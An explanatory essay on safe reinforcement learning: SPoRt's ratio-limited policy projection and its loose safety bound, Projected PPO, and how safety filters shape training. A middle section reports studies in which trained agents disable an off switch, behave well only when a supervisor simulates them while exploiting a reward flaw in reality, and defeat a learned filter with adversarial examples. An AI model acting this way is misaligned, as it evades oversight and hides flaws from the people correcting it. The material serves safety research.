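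For a small limit α, the mean can move by about ln α standard deviations, which is 0.113 when α is 1.12. All action dimensions share this allowance, so a robot that uses 0.06 of it to drive faster has only about 0.05 left for turning more sharply. A robot with 20 joints that all need to change equally could move each joint's mean by only about 0.006 standard deviations. The solver can handle many dimensions quickly, but this doesn't help much when the mean can barely move in any of them.

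Under this rule, α^T equals ε_max/ε_base, so the shifts over a whole episode can add up to about ln(ε_max/ε_base) standard deviations, which is 2.4 for the robot. This total doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a longer episode allows a smaller average shift per step.

The restriction to bell curves also excludes some policies that would satisfy the safety bound. For a base policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a limit of 1.12, a quantilizer would cut off the lowest 11 per cent of the base curve and scale up the rest by 1.12 if larger actions earned more reward. This moves the mean by 0.21, nearly twice as far as a bell curve can under the same bound on violations. Cloete and colleagues assume bell curves because this makes the projection simple to calculate.

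### Why the bound is loose

In the robot experiment, the tests found far fewer violations than the bound ε_base α^T allows. Cloete and colleagues attribute most of the gap to what they call "artificial probability mass". A policy's action probabilities must add up to 1, but the proof replaces them with the ceiling α π_base, which adds up to α. With α = 1.12, the proof therefore includes an extra 12 per cent of probability that no real policy could have, and some of it falls on actions that lead to violations. Each step multiplies the total by 1.12, so it grows from 1 to 10.8 over 21 steps.

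A real policy that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely. If the robot chooses sharp right turns more often, it chooses left turns less often, some of which might have led into the hazard. The proof leaves out any such reduction in risk.

The bound can be exact when α is greater than 1, although Cloete and colleagues write that it is tight only in the trivial case of α = 1, when the deployed policy equals the base policy. Their description is probably fair for most tasks. But suppose an agent chooses between two buttons at each of 21 steps, and fails only if it presses the red button every time. A base policy that presses the red button with probability 0.8 fails in about 0.9 per cent of episodes. A deployed policy with a ratio limit of 1.12 may press it with probability 0.896, and then fails in about 10 per cent of episodes, so the failure rate rises by the full factor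 of 1.12²¹. Without more information about the environment, then, nobody can prove a smaller factor.

The robot's task is probably quite different. If a single bad turn can cause a collision and the other actions make no difference, the deployed policy can raise the probability of a collision only by a factor of about 1.12, from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. In general, the relevant exponent is closer to the number of steps at which the robot must choose badly to cause a violation. An engineer who knew this number could use it instead of T, but she would need to understand how violations happen, and SPoRt assumes she lacks that knowledge.

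The bound is also unnecessarily high for collisions that happen early. A collision at step 7 involves only seven actions, so it can become at most α⁷ times as likely. For α = 1.12, that is a factor of 2.2 rather than 10.8. An engineer could certify early and late failures separately and add the results, although each part would need its own statistical margin. The gain would be smallest for late arrivals, which by definition use all 21 steps.

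Cloete and colleagues say that other bounds in the literature grow with episode length in a similar way. In their talk, they suggest that until someone finds a tighter bound, engineers could treat α more like a setting for how much risk to take and find good values by experiment. SPoRt would then still keep the deployed policy close to the base policy, but the engineer would no longer have a useful limit on the violation probability before the robot runs.

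### Choosing the episode length

Because the bound grows exponentially with T, the engineer should make episodes as short as the task permits. However, shortening them worsens the base policy's certified bound, because an episode that would have succeeded at step 25 counts as a violation if the limit is 21. If T is too short for the robot to reach the goal, every episode is a violation.

Cloete and colleagues explain how to find the time limit T that gives the best compromise. The engineer records the base policy's test episodes once, with a generous time limit. For each shorter T, she counts the recorded episodes that would have failed, calculates ε_base from the count, and then calculates the ratio limit α. She picks the T that gives the largest α. For the robot, this search gave T = 21 and α = 1.246.

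At an accepted violation probability of 10 per cent, the original limit of 100 steps would have given a worse α, only 1.04, even with no failures in 10,000 episodes. With a limit of 21 steps and about 45 failures, α is 1.12.

The search used ε_max = 1, at which the bound guarantees nothing. An engineer who wants a real guarantee would need to repeat the search with her own ε_max. With a lower ε_max, the best T is the same or longer, because the allowance she divides among the steps is smaller and an increase in the base policy's failures takes up a larger share of it.

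The search also uses the same episodes to choose T and to certify the base policy, which weakens the certificate slightly. Calculating 100 bounds and keeping the most favourable one gives 100 chances of being wrong. At β = 10⁻⁷, the chance that any of the 100 is wrong is still at most one in 100,000, whereas at 95 per cent confidence (β = 0.05) the same calculation would give no guarantee.

The number of steps also depends on how often the robot chooses an action. At the simulator's default control frequency, which is ten times higher, the 21-step episode would have had 210 steps, and the ratio limit would have been about 1.01 instead of 1.12. Choosing actions less often makes the robot slower to react to what it sees. That is acceptable for a slow robot on an empty floor, but a walking robot that must correct its balance many times per second couldn't save steps this way.

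Under the theorem, the limit can vary from step to step, as long as the product of the limits is no more than ε_max/ε_base. If speed depended mainly on seven of the 21 steps, the engineer could allow a ratio of 1.41 during those seven and hold the robot to the base policy for the other 14. Cloete and colleagues use one value of α throughout. An engineer who wanted to vary it would have to decide before the episode which steps get the larger limits.

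## How can the learned policy improve from data that the deployed policy collected?

The projection keeps the robot's behaviour within the ratio limit, but the training algorithm still has to improve a policy that the robot never runs. SPoRt does this with *Projected PPO*, which changes one term in the proximal policy optimization formula.

### Ordinary PPO

In each round of PPO, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps. The algorithm estimates the advantage of each action, adjusts the policy several times on that batch, and then discards the batch. PPO is model-free, and *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) says it treats the environment as a "black box".

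After the first adjustment, the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. PPO corrects for this by weighting each recorded action with a probability ratio:

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

Suppose a robot drove fast in 50 of 100 recorded attempts, and the adjusted policy would drive fast 60 per cent of the time. If each fast attempt counts 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times and each slow one 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times, the weighted average reward estimates the adjusted policy's average reward. This technique, *importance sampling*, works only if the denominator is the probability with which the robot actually chose the action.

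Averaging r × A over the batch, where A is the advantage, estimates how much the adjustments have gained. An algorithm that simply maximized this average would make larger changes than a small batch can justify. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore maximize a clipped version:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ξ, 1 + ξ) × A )

The clip function sets any ratio below 1 − ξ to 1 − ξ and any ratio above 1 + ξ to 1 + ξ. With ξ = 0.2, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad action less than 0.8 times as likely, doesn't improve the objective any further. The minimum keeps the full penalty when an adjustment has gone the wrong way, for example by making a bad action more likely, so reversing the change still improves the objective.

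Schulman and colleagues tested the effect on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ξ = 0.2, and −0.39 without clipping or any other limit. The second average was negative because training on one task left the policy much worse than random.

In ordinary PPO, π_old is both the previous version of the learned policy and the policy that collected the data. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it the behavior policy. When there is a projection between the learned policy and the deployed policy, the previous learned policy differs from the policy that collected the data, and the designer has to choose which one goes in the denominator of PPO's probability ratio.

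### Projected PPO, line by line

Cloete and colleagues first train the network that estimates the value function for 2,500 steps while the robot runs the unchanged base policy. The base policy's certificate covers these episodes. Without this warm start, the first advantage estimates would be mostly noise, and the first updates would push a competent policy in random directions.

The learned policy starts as a copy of the base policy, so at first the projection has nothing to correct.

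The main loop then starts with the robot running the deployed policy for 128 steps. The computer stores each action's log probability density so that it doesn't have to solve the projection problem again during the update.

The algorithm now estimates the advantages. For each step it calculates how much better things went than the value function predicted:

δ = reward + γ × v(next state) − v(state)

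If the predicted return is 2.0 for the current state and 2.1 for the next, and the robot receives a reward of 0.05, then δ is 0.05 + 0.99 × 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.129. The advantage estimate for a step is its δ plus the δ of each later step of the same episode in the batch, multiplied by 0.99 × 0.95 once for every step of delay. Because the robot ran the deployed policy throughout, these are advantages for the deployed policy.

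The update changes the learned policy's parameters to maximize the average of:

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A ), with r = π_task,new(a|s) / π_proj,old(a|s)

The computer goes through the 128 steps four times in groups of 32, making one small adjustment after each group, 16 in total. Finally, it fits the value function to the returns the robot received. The next batch starts with a new deployed policy, projected from the new learned policy.

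### Why the deployed policy belongs in the denominator

A one-step task with two actions shows what would happen with the other choice. The robot drives either slowly, for a reward of 0, or fast, for a reward of 1. The base policy drives fast half the time. With a ratio limit of 1.12, the deployed policy can drive fast at most 56 per cent of the time. The table shows the learned policy's probability of driving fast if every update goes as far as the clipping allows.

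| After update | Deployed policy | Learned policy, ratio to its previous version | Learned policy, ratio to the deployed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.56 | almost 1 | 0.67 |

If the denominator is the previous learned policy, the ratio resets to 1 with every batch, and the learned policy can move another 20 per cent. The deployed policy reached its limit after the first update, so the robot's behaviour no longer changes and the data keep favouring fast driving. If the denominator is the deployed policy, the learned policy stops at 1.2 × 0.56 = 0.67.

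The same thing happens with bell curves. If the reward rises in proportion to the action and the ratio is reset to 1, the average push on the learned mean doesn't weaken as the mean moves away from the data. Once the mean passes the large recorded actions, they begin to pull it back, but the small ones, which have negative advantages, push it away more strongly than before, and the two changes cancel.

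This drift doesn't make the robot less safe, because the projection still applies, but it makes the learned policy slower to correct. Suppose that driving fast later turns out to be the worse choice, perhaps because the robot's behaviour at other steps has changed. If the learned policy's probability of driving fast is 0.67, one update can bring it below 0.56, and the robot then drives fast less often. If the probability is almost 1, getting below 0.56 takes at least three updates, and probably more, since small adjustments to a network barely change a probability that is close to 1. The same network also controls every other state, so pointless changes in one state can disturb the policy elsewhere.

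The wrong denominator also makes the estimate wrong. If the learned policy drives fast 80 per cent of the time, its expected reward is 0.8. The deployed policy, which collected the data, drives fast 56 per cent of the time, so weighting the fast attempts by 0.8/0.56 gives the correct estimate of 0.8. Dividing instead by the learned policy's previous probability, also 0.8, gives weights of 1 and an estimate of 0.56.

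### Clipping does not limit the ratio

Clipping only roughly keeps the learned policy within the clipping ratio of the deployed policy, though Cloete and colleagues write that it prevents any further drift. With ξ = 0.2, the clipping range ends at 1.2, but Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that ordinary PPO produced ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks.

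Clipping stops a recorded action from contributing to further increases in its own ratio. But all the actions share one network, so updates for other actions can still increase that ratio. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the overall gradient points towards a higher ratio and the step is small enough. In a sample of a million recorded actions, they found that the gradient met this condition in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

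In ordinary PPO, every ratio is 1 when an update begins, but in Projected PPO the learned and deployed policies already differ wherever the projection has changed the action distribution. In the first section's turning example, the learned policy has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while the deployed policy has a mean of about −0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. Before any adjustment, the ratio is about 1.6 for a turn of −0.7 and 0.45 for driving straight ahead. Only about a fifth of the robot's turning actions have ratios between 0.8 and 1.2.

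For the other four-fifths, the clipping removes every gradient that would widen the gap and keeps those that would narrow it, so the objective mostly pulls the learned policy back towards the deployed one. This helps prevent drift, but it also means much of the batch contributes nothing to the update.

None of this affects the safety bound, which depends only on the projection. The computer projects whatever distribution the network outputs, so the result stays within the ratio limit even if the learned policy has drifted far away. If the clipping fails, the engineer loses performance and training time.

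### Nobody has proved that the deployed policy improves

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, has a theorem about improvement. As Wang and colleagues state it, the new policy's performance is at least the estimated performance minus a penalty:

C × (largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state)

An update that raises the estimate by more than the penalty is certain to improve the policy. C is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, a factor of 39,600 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee covers only tiny steps. In practice, TRPO uses a looser limit. PPO uses clipping instead, but Wang and colleagues show that clipping doesn't enforce the limit. Ordinary PPO therefore isn't guaranteed to improve the policy either, but its objective at least estimates the gain of the policy that the agent will run next.

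Projected PPO's objective estimates the gain of the new learned policy over the old deployed policy, but the robot then runs a third policy, a new projection. Cloete and colleagues prove five theorems about the certificate, the bound on violations and the projection, but none about the return.

The learned policy can improve while the deployed policy gets worse. Suppose the robot can turn sharply for a reward of 10, turn gently for 5, or stand still for 0. The base policy chooses each action a third of the time, and the ratio limit is 1.2, so the deployed policy can choose each action at most 40 per cent of the time.

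| | Sharp turn (10) | Gentle turn (5) | Stand still (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old deployed policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 6.0 |
| New learned policy | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 6.4 |
| New deployed policy | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 5.8 |

The new learned policy earns more, and its ratios to the old deployed policy all lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The projection cuts the probability of the sharp turn back to 0.40. Under SPoRt's KL rule, it divides the remaining 0.60 between the other two actions in the same proportions as the learned policy. The robot now makes fewer gentle turns and stands still more often than before, without making more sharp turns to compensate.

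An update based on 128 noisy steps might make this change, although a perfect optimizer would not, because taking probability away from standing still would gain more. Such losses may well be small when averaged over many updates. Cloete and colleagues publish one training curve, which rises gradually and then levels off. It comes from a run with α = 100, where the deployed mean can move about 2.5 of the base policy's standard deviations in one action dimension, compared with 0.11 at α = 1.12. The curve is therefore little evidence about training under a tight limit.

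An engineer could check each update before the robot runs it by computing the new projection in the 128 recorded states and weighting the recorded advantages by π_proj,new/π_proj,old. This would take 128 extra projections of a few milliseconds each. The estimate could reveal a large loss but would be too noisy to confirm a small gain.

### Separating the correction from the step limit

The old policy in PPO's formula has two functions, and Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, separate them. Importance sampling requires the policy that collected the data, π_behav. To limit the size of the update, the algorithm can use any recent policy, which they call the proximal policy, π_prox. Their *decoupled* objective is:

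(π_prox / π_behav) × min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ξ, 1 + ξ) × A ), with r = π_new / π_prox

If π_prox equals π_behav, the fraction in front is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary PPO.

Tests of the decoupled objective on 16 video games delayed the data, so that each update used records from a policy several rounds old. Ordinary PPO has to use the same policy to calculate the importance weights and to limit the size of each step. When this was the most recent policy, the weights were wrong, and even short delays made training very unstable. When it was the policy that collected the data, the weights were right, but limiting steps relative to an outdated policy hindered learning. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 steps.

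In these terms, Projected PPO uses the deployed policy for both purposes, like the version that had correct weights but learned more slowly. The comparison isn't exact, because the ratio limit makes SPoRt's deployed policy differ from the learned one even when the data are fresh. In the video games, an old policy differs from the current one only because of the delay.

SPoRt could use the decoupled objective with the deployed policy as π_behav and the previous learned policy as π_prox. The importance weights would still be correct and every clipped ratio would start at 1, so more of the batch would contribute to each update. But the learned policy in the two-action example would again drift from 0.60 to 0.72, 0.86 and almost 1, because each step would be limited relative to the previous learned policy. Hilton and colleagues wanted to control how fast a policy changes, while SPoRt has to control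 how far the learned policy gets from the deployed one. Cloete and colleagues report no experiments with other denominators, so it isn't clear how much their choice slows learning.

### Which action counts when a safety filter acts

With a safety filter, the designer has to decide whether the update should use the proposed action or the executed one.

Markgraf and colleagues describe two consistent answers. The first is to count the filter as part of the environment, so that the learned policy's action is the one it proposed. PPO can then run unchanged, with the ratio π_new(proposed)/π_old(proposed). The filter treats a proposal the same way whichever policy made it, so its effect cancels, as the environment's probabilities did in the proof of SPoRt's bound.

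Using the executed action in this ratio would be a mistake. If the learned policy has a mean turn of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the filter allows no turn sharper than −0.4, about 69 per cent of the executed turns are exactly −0.4. The bell curve's density at −0.4 does not account for the turns that the filter changed to that value.

The other answer is to treat the filter as part of the policy. The policy's action is then the one executed, and the policy update has to account for how the filter changes a proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both approaches, but their analysis of the updates does not cover PPO.

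The choice of which action to record matters most for methods whose *critic*, the learned value estimate, takes an action as input. PPO's critic takes only the state, but Soft Actor-Critic, which reuses old data, learns the action value q(s, a) and adjusts the policy towards actions with high values. If the filter changes a proposed turn of −0.9 to −0.4 and the computer records the result under −0.9, the critic learns the value of −0.4 as the value of −0.9. This does no harm as long as the filter would always make the same correction. The values are wrong if the filter later changes, or if the policy update treats them as the values of unfiltered actions.

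*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* trains the critic on the executed action because that action produced the next state and the reward. For the same reason, the critic's estimate of future returns should also use the filtered next action.

A critic trained this way has no data on actions beyond the filter's limit, so its values there are extrapolated, and the policy might learn to propose actions whose values are too high. The method reduces this risk by penalizing the policy for proposals that violate the filter's safety condition. Action aliasing remains even with a suitable critic.

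### What the deployed policy's data leave out

SPoRt's importance weights are correct, but they can only reweight actions that the robot has taken. The deployed policy explores less than the base policy, and Projected PPO gives no bonus for randomness. The ratio limit does restrict how narrow the deployed policy's bell curve can become. In one dimension, its standard deviation can't fall below the base policy's divided by α, so it keeps at least 89 per cent of the base policy's spread at α = 1.12 but could fall to 20 per cent at α = 5.

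The ratio limit has a larger effect on actions that the base policy rarely takes. If the base policy makes some sharp turn once in 1,000 steps, it would make about 30 in 30,000 training steps. The deployed policy can raise that expected number to at most 34, however promising the turn looks. If the turn is useful only in a situation that accounts for a twentieth of those steps, the algorithm may have to estimate its value from one or two attempts. An agent that ran the learned policy would soon make the turn often enough to learn whether it is useful.

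The engineer might also want to estimate from the data how the learned policy would perform if the robot ran it. Projected PPO weights each step separately, so it doesn't correct for the different states that the learned policy would reach. To weight whole episodes instead, the engineer has to multiply the ratios π_task/π_proj over all the steps, and these products vary so much that a few episodes largely determine the estimate.

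In the turning example, the average squared ratio at one step is about 1.5. If the two policies differed this much at each of 14 steps, the average squared weight of an episode would be about 1.5¹⁴, or roughly 300. The usual rule of thumb divides the number of episodes by this figure, so the training run's 2,200 episodes would give about as much information as seven episodes with the learned policy, far too few to measure a violation probability of around 1 per cent.

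## Does the learned policy itself become safe?

SPoRt's training data can't show how safe the learned policy would be without the correction, but the training algorithm's objective gives some indication. Some algorithms optimize for reward with the correction in place, so the learned policy may depend on the correction or get around it. Others optimize for the reward the policy would get without the correction. In both cases, the learned policy avoids unsafe behavior only to the extent that the reward discourages it.

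### A model of corrected actions

Langlois and Everitt add one element to the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. The new element is a function:

P_A(a | π, s)

It gives the probability that an agent with policy π executes action a in state s. This probability is π(a|s) without a correction and π_proj(a|s) in SPoRt.

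The function depends on the whole policy, not just on one proposed action, so it can describe a supervisor who checks how the agent would act in other situations or who inspects its neural network. It can also describe unintended changes, such as a damaged motor.

The model generalizes earlier work by Orseau and Armstrong. Their paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) studied interruptions in which a fixed policy temporarily takes over from the agent. As Langlois and Everitt summarize it, the paper showed that the Q-learning algorithm ignores such interruptions, while the Sarsa algorithm takes them into account unless it is modified.

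Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to any correction, and find that the result depends on what the algorithm optimizes.

Evolution strategies maximize the reward directly by testing variations of the whole policy and keeping the changes that raise the total reward. The ideal result is the policy that earns the most with the correction in place, so it can include ways of avoiding the correction. The agent may move to states where the correction restricts it less, for example by disabling an off switch. It may also change its own outputs, such as by making its network look harmless to a supervisor.

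Q-learning estimates the action value q(s, a) by repeatedly moving it towards a target:

reward + γ × max q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers all next actions a′, including those that the correction would prevent. This formula, the Bellman optimality equation, doesn't include P_A. Its solution is the best policy for an environment without the correction.

Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one next action, which can be chosen in two ways when actions are corrected. *Virtual Sarsa* draws it from the learned policy, and Langlois and Everitt prove that this reaches the same solution as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent executes. Its values therefore include the effects of later corrections, but it chooses the current action as if that action would not be corrected. It can learn to steer towards states with less correction, but not to disguise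 its outputs.

Empirical Sarsa may also have no solution to converge to. In a counterexample with γ = 0.9, action A is worth 2, action B is worth −2, and action C gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. As long as the agent sometimes chooses A, C is worth more than 2, so the policy should always choose C. But if it always chooses C, the correction replaces C with B. C is then worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the policy should switch to A.

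### What the algorithms did in experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in reality or in simulation, and 10 per cent of the time the environment reverses its choice. Doing the task as intended gives a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

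They trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above. The last two columns come from grid worlds that Leike and colleagues designed. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, drinking a bottle of whisky earns a small reward but makes 90 per cent of the agent's later actions random.

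| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | reality | behaves | exploits | 2.7 | yes | no |

An agent that always did the task as intended would average 1.8. The Q-learning agent does much worse, because it tries to exploit the flaw in the reward and the supervisor stops it every time. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning's failure is arguably preferable, since it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

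Ignoring corrections also has a drawback. The algorithms that don't interfere with the off switch also drink the whisky, because they don't account for the randomness of their later actions.

Leike and colleagues had suspected that Q-learning and Sarsa behave differently because Q-learning is *off-policy* and Sarsa is *on-policy*. An off-policy algorithm estimates the value of one policy while following another, whereas an on-policy algorithm evaluates the policy it follows. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning. The outcome depends on which next action the algorithm uses in its value estimate.

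The proofs for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa require the agent to execute every action in every state again and again. A filter that blocks all unsafe actions makes this impossible, so the proofs don't apply to training with one.

### Where SPoRt and safety filters fit

The theorems do not cover policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Langlois and Everitt tested an early policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, on a one-step task with three actions whose rewards were 1, 0 and −1. The correction favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged a reward of −0.46. REINFORCE proposed the two better actions about equally often and averaged −0.54, while evolution strategies averaged 0.55. Langlois and Everitt leave an explanation to future work, so the following comparison with SPoRt is an inference from the formulas.

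Projected PPO seems closest to Empirical Sarsa. Its advantages are those of the deployed policy, so they include the effects of later corrections. But the numerator of its probability ratio is the learned policy's probability, so the update treats the current action as if no correction applied.

If this is right, SPoRt's learned policy could learn to favour states where the projection restricts it less, though the safety bound would still hold. Those states are probably ones where the base policy is more random, because the same ratio limit allows a larger shift there.

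The comparison also suggests that the learned policy's reward doesn't have to depend on the correction. By the policy improvement theorem, a policy that always chose the action with the highest value under the deployed policy would earn at least as much reward without the correction as the deployed policy does. Projected PPO only moves the learned policy toward this one, and earning more reward doesn't make a policy safer.

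Discounting shrinks the robot's arrival bonus by 1 per cent per step. If only that bonus counts, a shortcut that saves two steps raises the expected return as long as it adds less than about 2 percentage points to the risk of a collision. The base policy failed in about 0.45 per cent of its test episodes, so a learned policy could get a higher return while failing several times as often. Nobody has measured whether the learned policy does fail more often, and running it alone would void the certificate.

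Training that treats a safety filter as part of the environment is closer to direct reward maximization, because the filter's response becomes part of the environment's behavior. Langlois and Everitt point out that even Q-learning takes a correction into account if it is trained on the action chosen before the correction. Q-learning would then avoid the whisky.

A policy trained this way may therefore rely on the filter. Beside the hazard, it could propose the sharpest possible turn at every step and leave the filter to reduce each turn to a safe one. It could also find actions the filter wrongly accepts. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to defeat a learned filter with adversarial examples, inputs that cause a neural network to make mistakes.

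### Action aliasing in numbers

Even when the reward favours a safe action, the filter can keep the learned policy from finding it. Suppose a policy always proposes the same turn in a given state. The filter allows no turn sharper than −0.4, and an executed turn u has value 1 − 10(u + 0.3)², so the best turn is −0.3.

| Proposed turn | Executed turn | Value |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.4 | 0.900 |
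| −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.900 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.900 |
| −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.975 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.000 |

If the policy proposes −0.9, a slightly gentler proposal has the same value because of action aliasing, so the algorithm gets no signal to change it. As a result, the robot drives a little worse than it could while the filter is on, and it would turn far too sharply if the filter were removed.

Markgraf and colleagues compare the gradient, the direction in which the algorithm changes the policy, under the two approaches to safety filters. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic estimates the value of proposed actions. A perfect critic would assign the same value to all turns sharper than −0.4, so its slope there would be zero. In practice, the critic is a network fitted to data, and its errors may leave some slope that keeps changing the policy.

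If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the example, the critic's slope at the executed turn of −0.4 is 2 towards a gentler turn. But moving the proposal slightly away from −0.9 doesn't change the executed turn, so the algorithm multiplies 2 by 0, and the gradient is zero however inaccurate the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm in this approach.

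With two action dimensions, such as drive and turning, the gradient disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions. The policy can still improve along the boundary, unless it is stuck at a corner.

Randomness also helps. If the robot draws its proposals from a bell curve with a mean of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4, about 11 per cent of them are gentler than −0.4 and reach the environment unchanged, which gives the algorithm some information about gentler turns. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches make identical updates for algorithms that use random policies and a critic that takes only the state as input.

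They tested both approaches in simulation on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. With TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, the approaches performed similarly on the pendulum. On the other tasks, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better. The average return for the quadrotor was −49, compared with −66 when the filter was part of the policy. Several training runs with the filter in the policy did not converge.

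### Penalizing corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

w × (proposed action − executed action)²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. In the turning example with w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for proposing −0.9 and 0.16 for proposing −0.8, so the policy moves towards −0.4. Once it is within the safe range, the critic's own slope moves it on to −0.3. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents trained with such proportional penalties often outperform those trained with constant penalties or none. Another group's experiments on real quadrotors gave similar results.

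If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the missing gradient. Researchers instead add the penalty directly to the policy update. This penalty covers only the current step and can move a proposed action only as far as the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic, which estimates all future penalties from the proposed action and can also move the policy into the interior of the safe set. With TD3, one of these two methods always matched or beat the filter-as-environment approach with a reward penalty, but putting the filter inside the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

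The number of corrections shows how much the learned policy still depends on the filter. The table gives averages for the filter-as-environment approach. A2C is an algorithm that learns a stochastic policy.

| Task, algorithm and weight | Corrections without penalty | Corrections with penalty | Return without penalty | Return with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, TD3, w = 2 | 194 | 46 | −49 | −43 |
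| Battery and heat pump, TD3, w = 1 | 17 | 0 | −16 | −23 |
| Pendulum, A2C, w = 0.5 | 170 | 0.5 | −177 | −25 |
| Obstacles, A2C, w = 1 | 57 | 100 | −19 | −50 |

The penalty improved the quadrotor and pendulum policies and made them less dependent on the filter. For the battery and heat pump, it eliminated the corrections but reduced the return. It backfired in the obstacle task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, and Markgraf and colleagues found it difficult to balance performance against safety.

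A learned policy can also become nearly independent of the filter without a penalty. On the pendulum, TD3 averaged only 0.01 corrections. The safe states in this task surround the upright position that the reward favours, so safety and performance largely coincide. Even so, A2C needed 170 corrections on the same task.

Markgraf and colleagues report no tests with the filter removed. An episode in which the policy needs no corrections would have gone the same way without the filter. But they evaluated each trained policy on only ten random seeds. With 95 per cent confidence, ten episodes without a correction show only that the policy would need one in at most 26 per cent of episodes. This is too little evidence for removing the filter from a dangerous machine.

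An engineer could add a similar penalty to SPoRt, for example on the KL divergence between the learned policy and its projection. If the learned policy then respected the ratio limit in every state, removing the projection would change nothing. But she could check this only in recorded states, and removing the projection would save just a few milliseconds per step.

### Training a policy to run without its filter

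Some researchers do intend to remove the filter. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) point out that using a filter to make training safe doesn't guarantee that the policy will be safe without it. Their method uses a filter to teach the policy, then runs the policy alone.

The method trains a network to imitate an expert controller. After each imitation step, it takes several safety steps. In each safety step, it uses the filter to find the closest safe alternative to the network's current action, then adjusts the network towards that alternative. Keeping the two kinds of step separate avoids combining imitation and safety in a single objective, where the result depends heavily on the weight given to safety.

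Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated racing car. Their filter accepts an action only if a model of the car predicts that the car could then brake and return to the centre without leaving the track. They ran the trained policies without a filter and counted the episodes in which the car left the permitted part of the track or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

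| Training method | Episodes with a violation | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitating the expert with a filter | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation plus a safety penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

This is direct evidence that a policy can become much safer without a filter and stay just as fast. Safe examples alone aren't enough, since the policies that imitated the filtered expert still failed in 6.7 per cent of episodes.

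But 1 per cent is an average over six training runs with 120 test episodes each. Four of the policies had no violations, one had two and one had five. At 95 per cent confidence, 120 episodes without a violation bound the violation probability at about 2.5 per cent. At the much higher confidence level that Cloete and colleagues use for SPoRt, the bound is about 13 per cent. The expert with its filter had no violations in 120 episodes, and its laps took 5.219 seconds, only 1.6 per cent longer than those of the interleaved policy, so an engineer who cares about safety might well prefer the filtered expert.

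Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the network's actions approach the safe ones in the states used for training. The theorem does not cover other states, and the racing task does not meet its conditions. The filter intervened in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states used in the safety steps. Because one network chooses the actions in all states, these steps also changed its actions in states that needed no correction, which accounted for 88 to 95 per cent of the total squared change.

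The improvement seems to have come mainly from the training data. The policy in training helps determine which states the car reaches, and the expert then demonstrates what to do there. Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on the data from an interleaved run, and the violation rate was 3.6 per cent, compared with 31 per cent when the data came from an ordinary imitation run.

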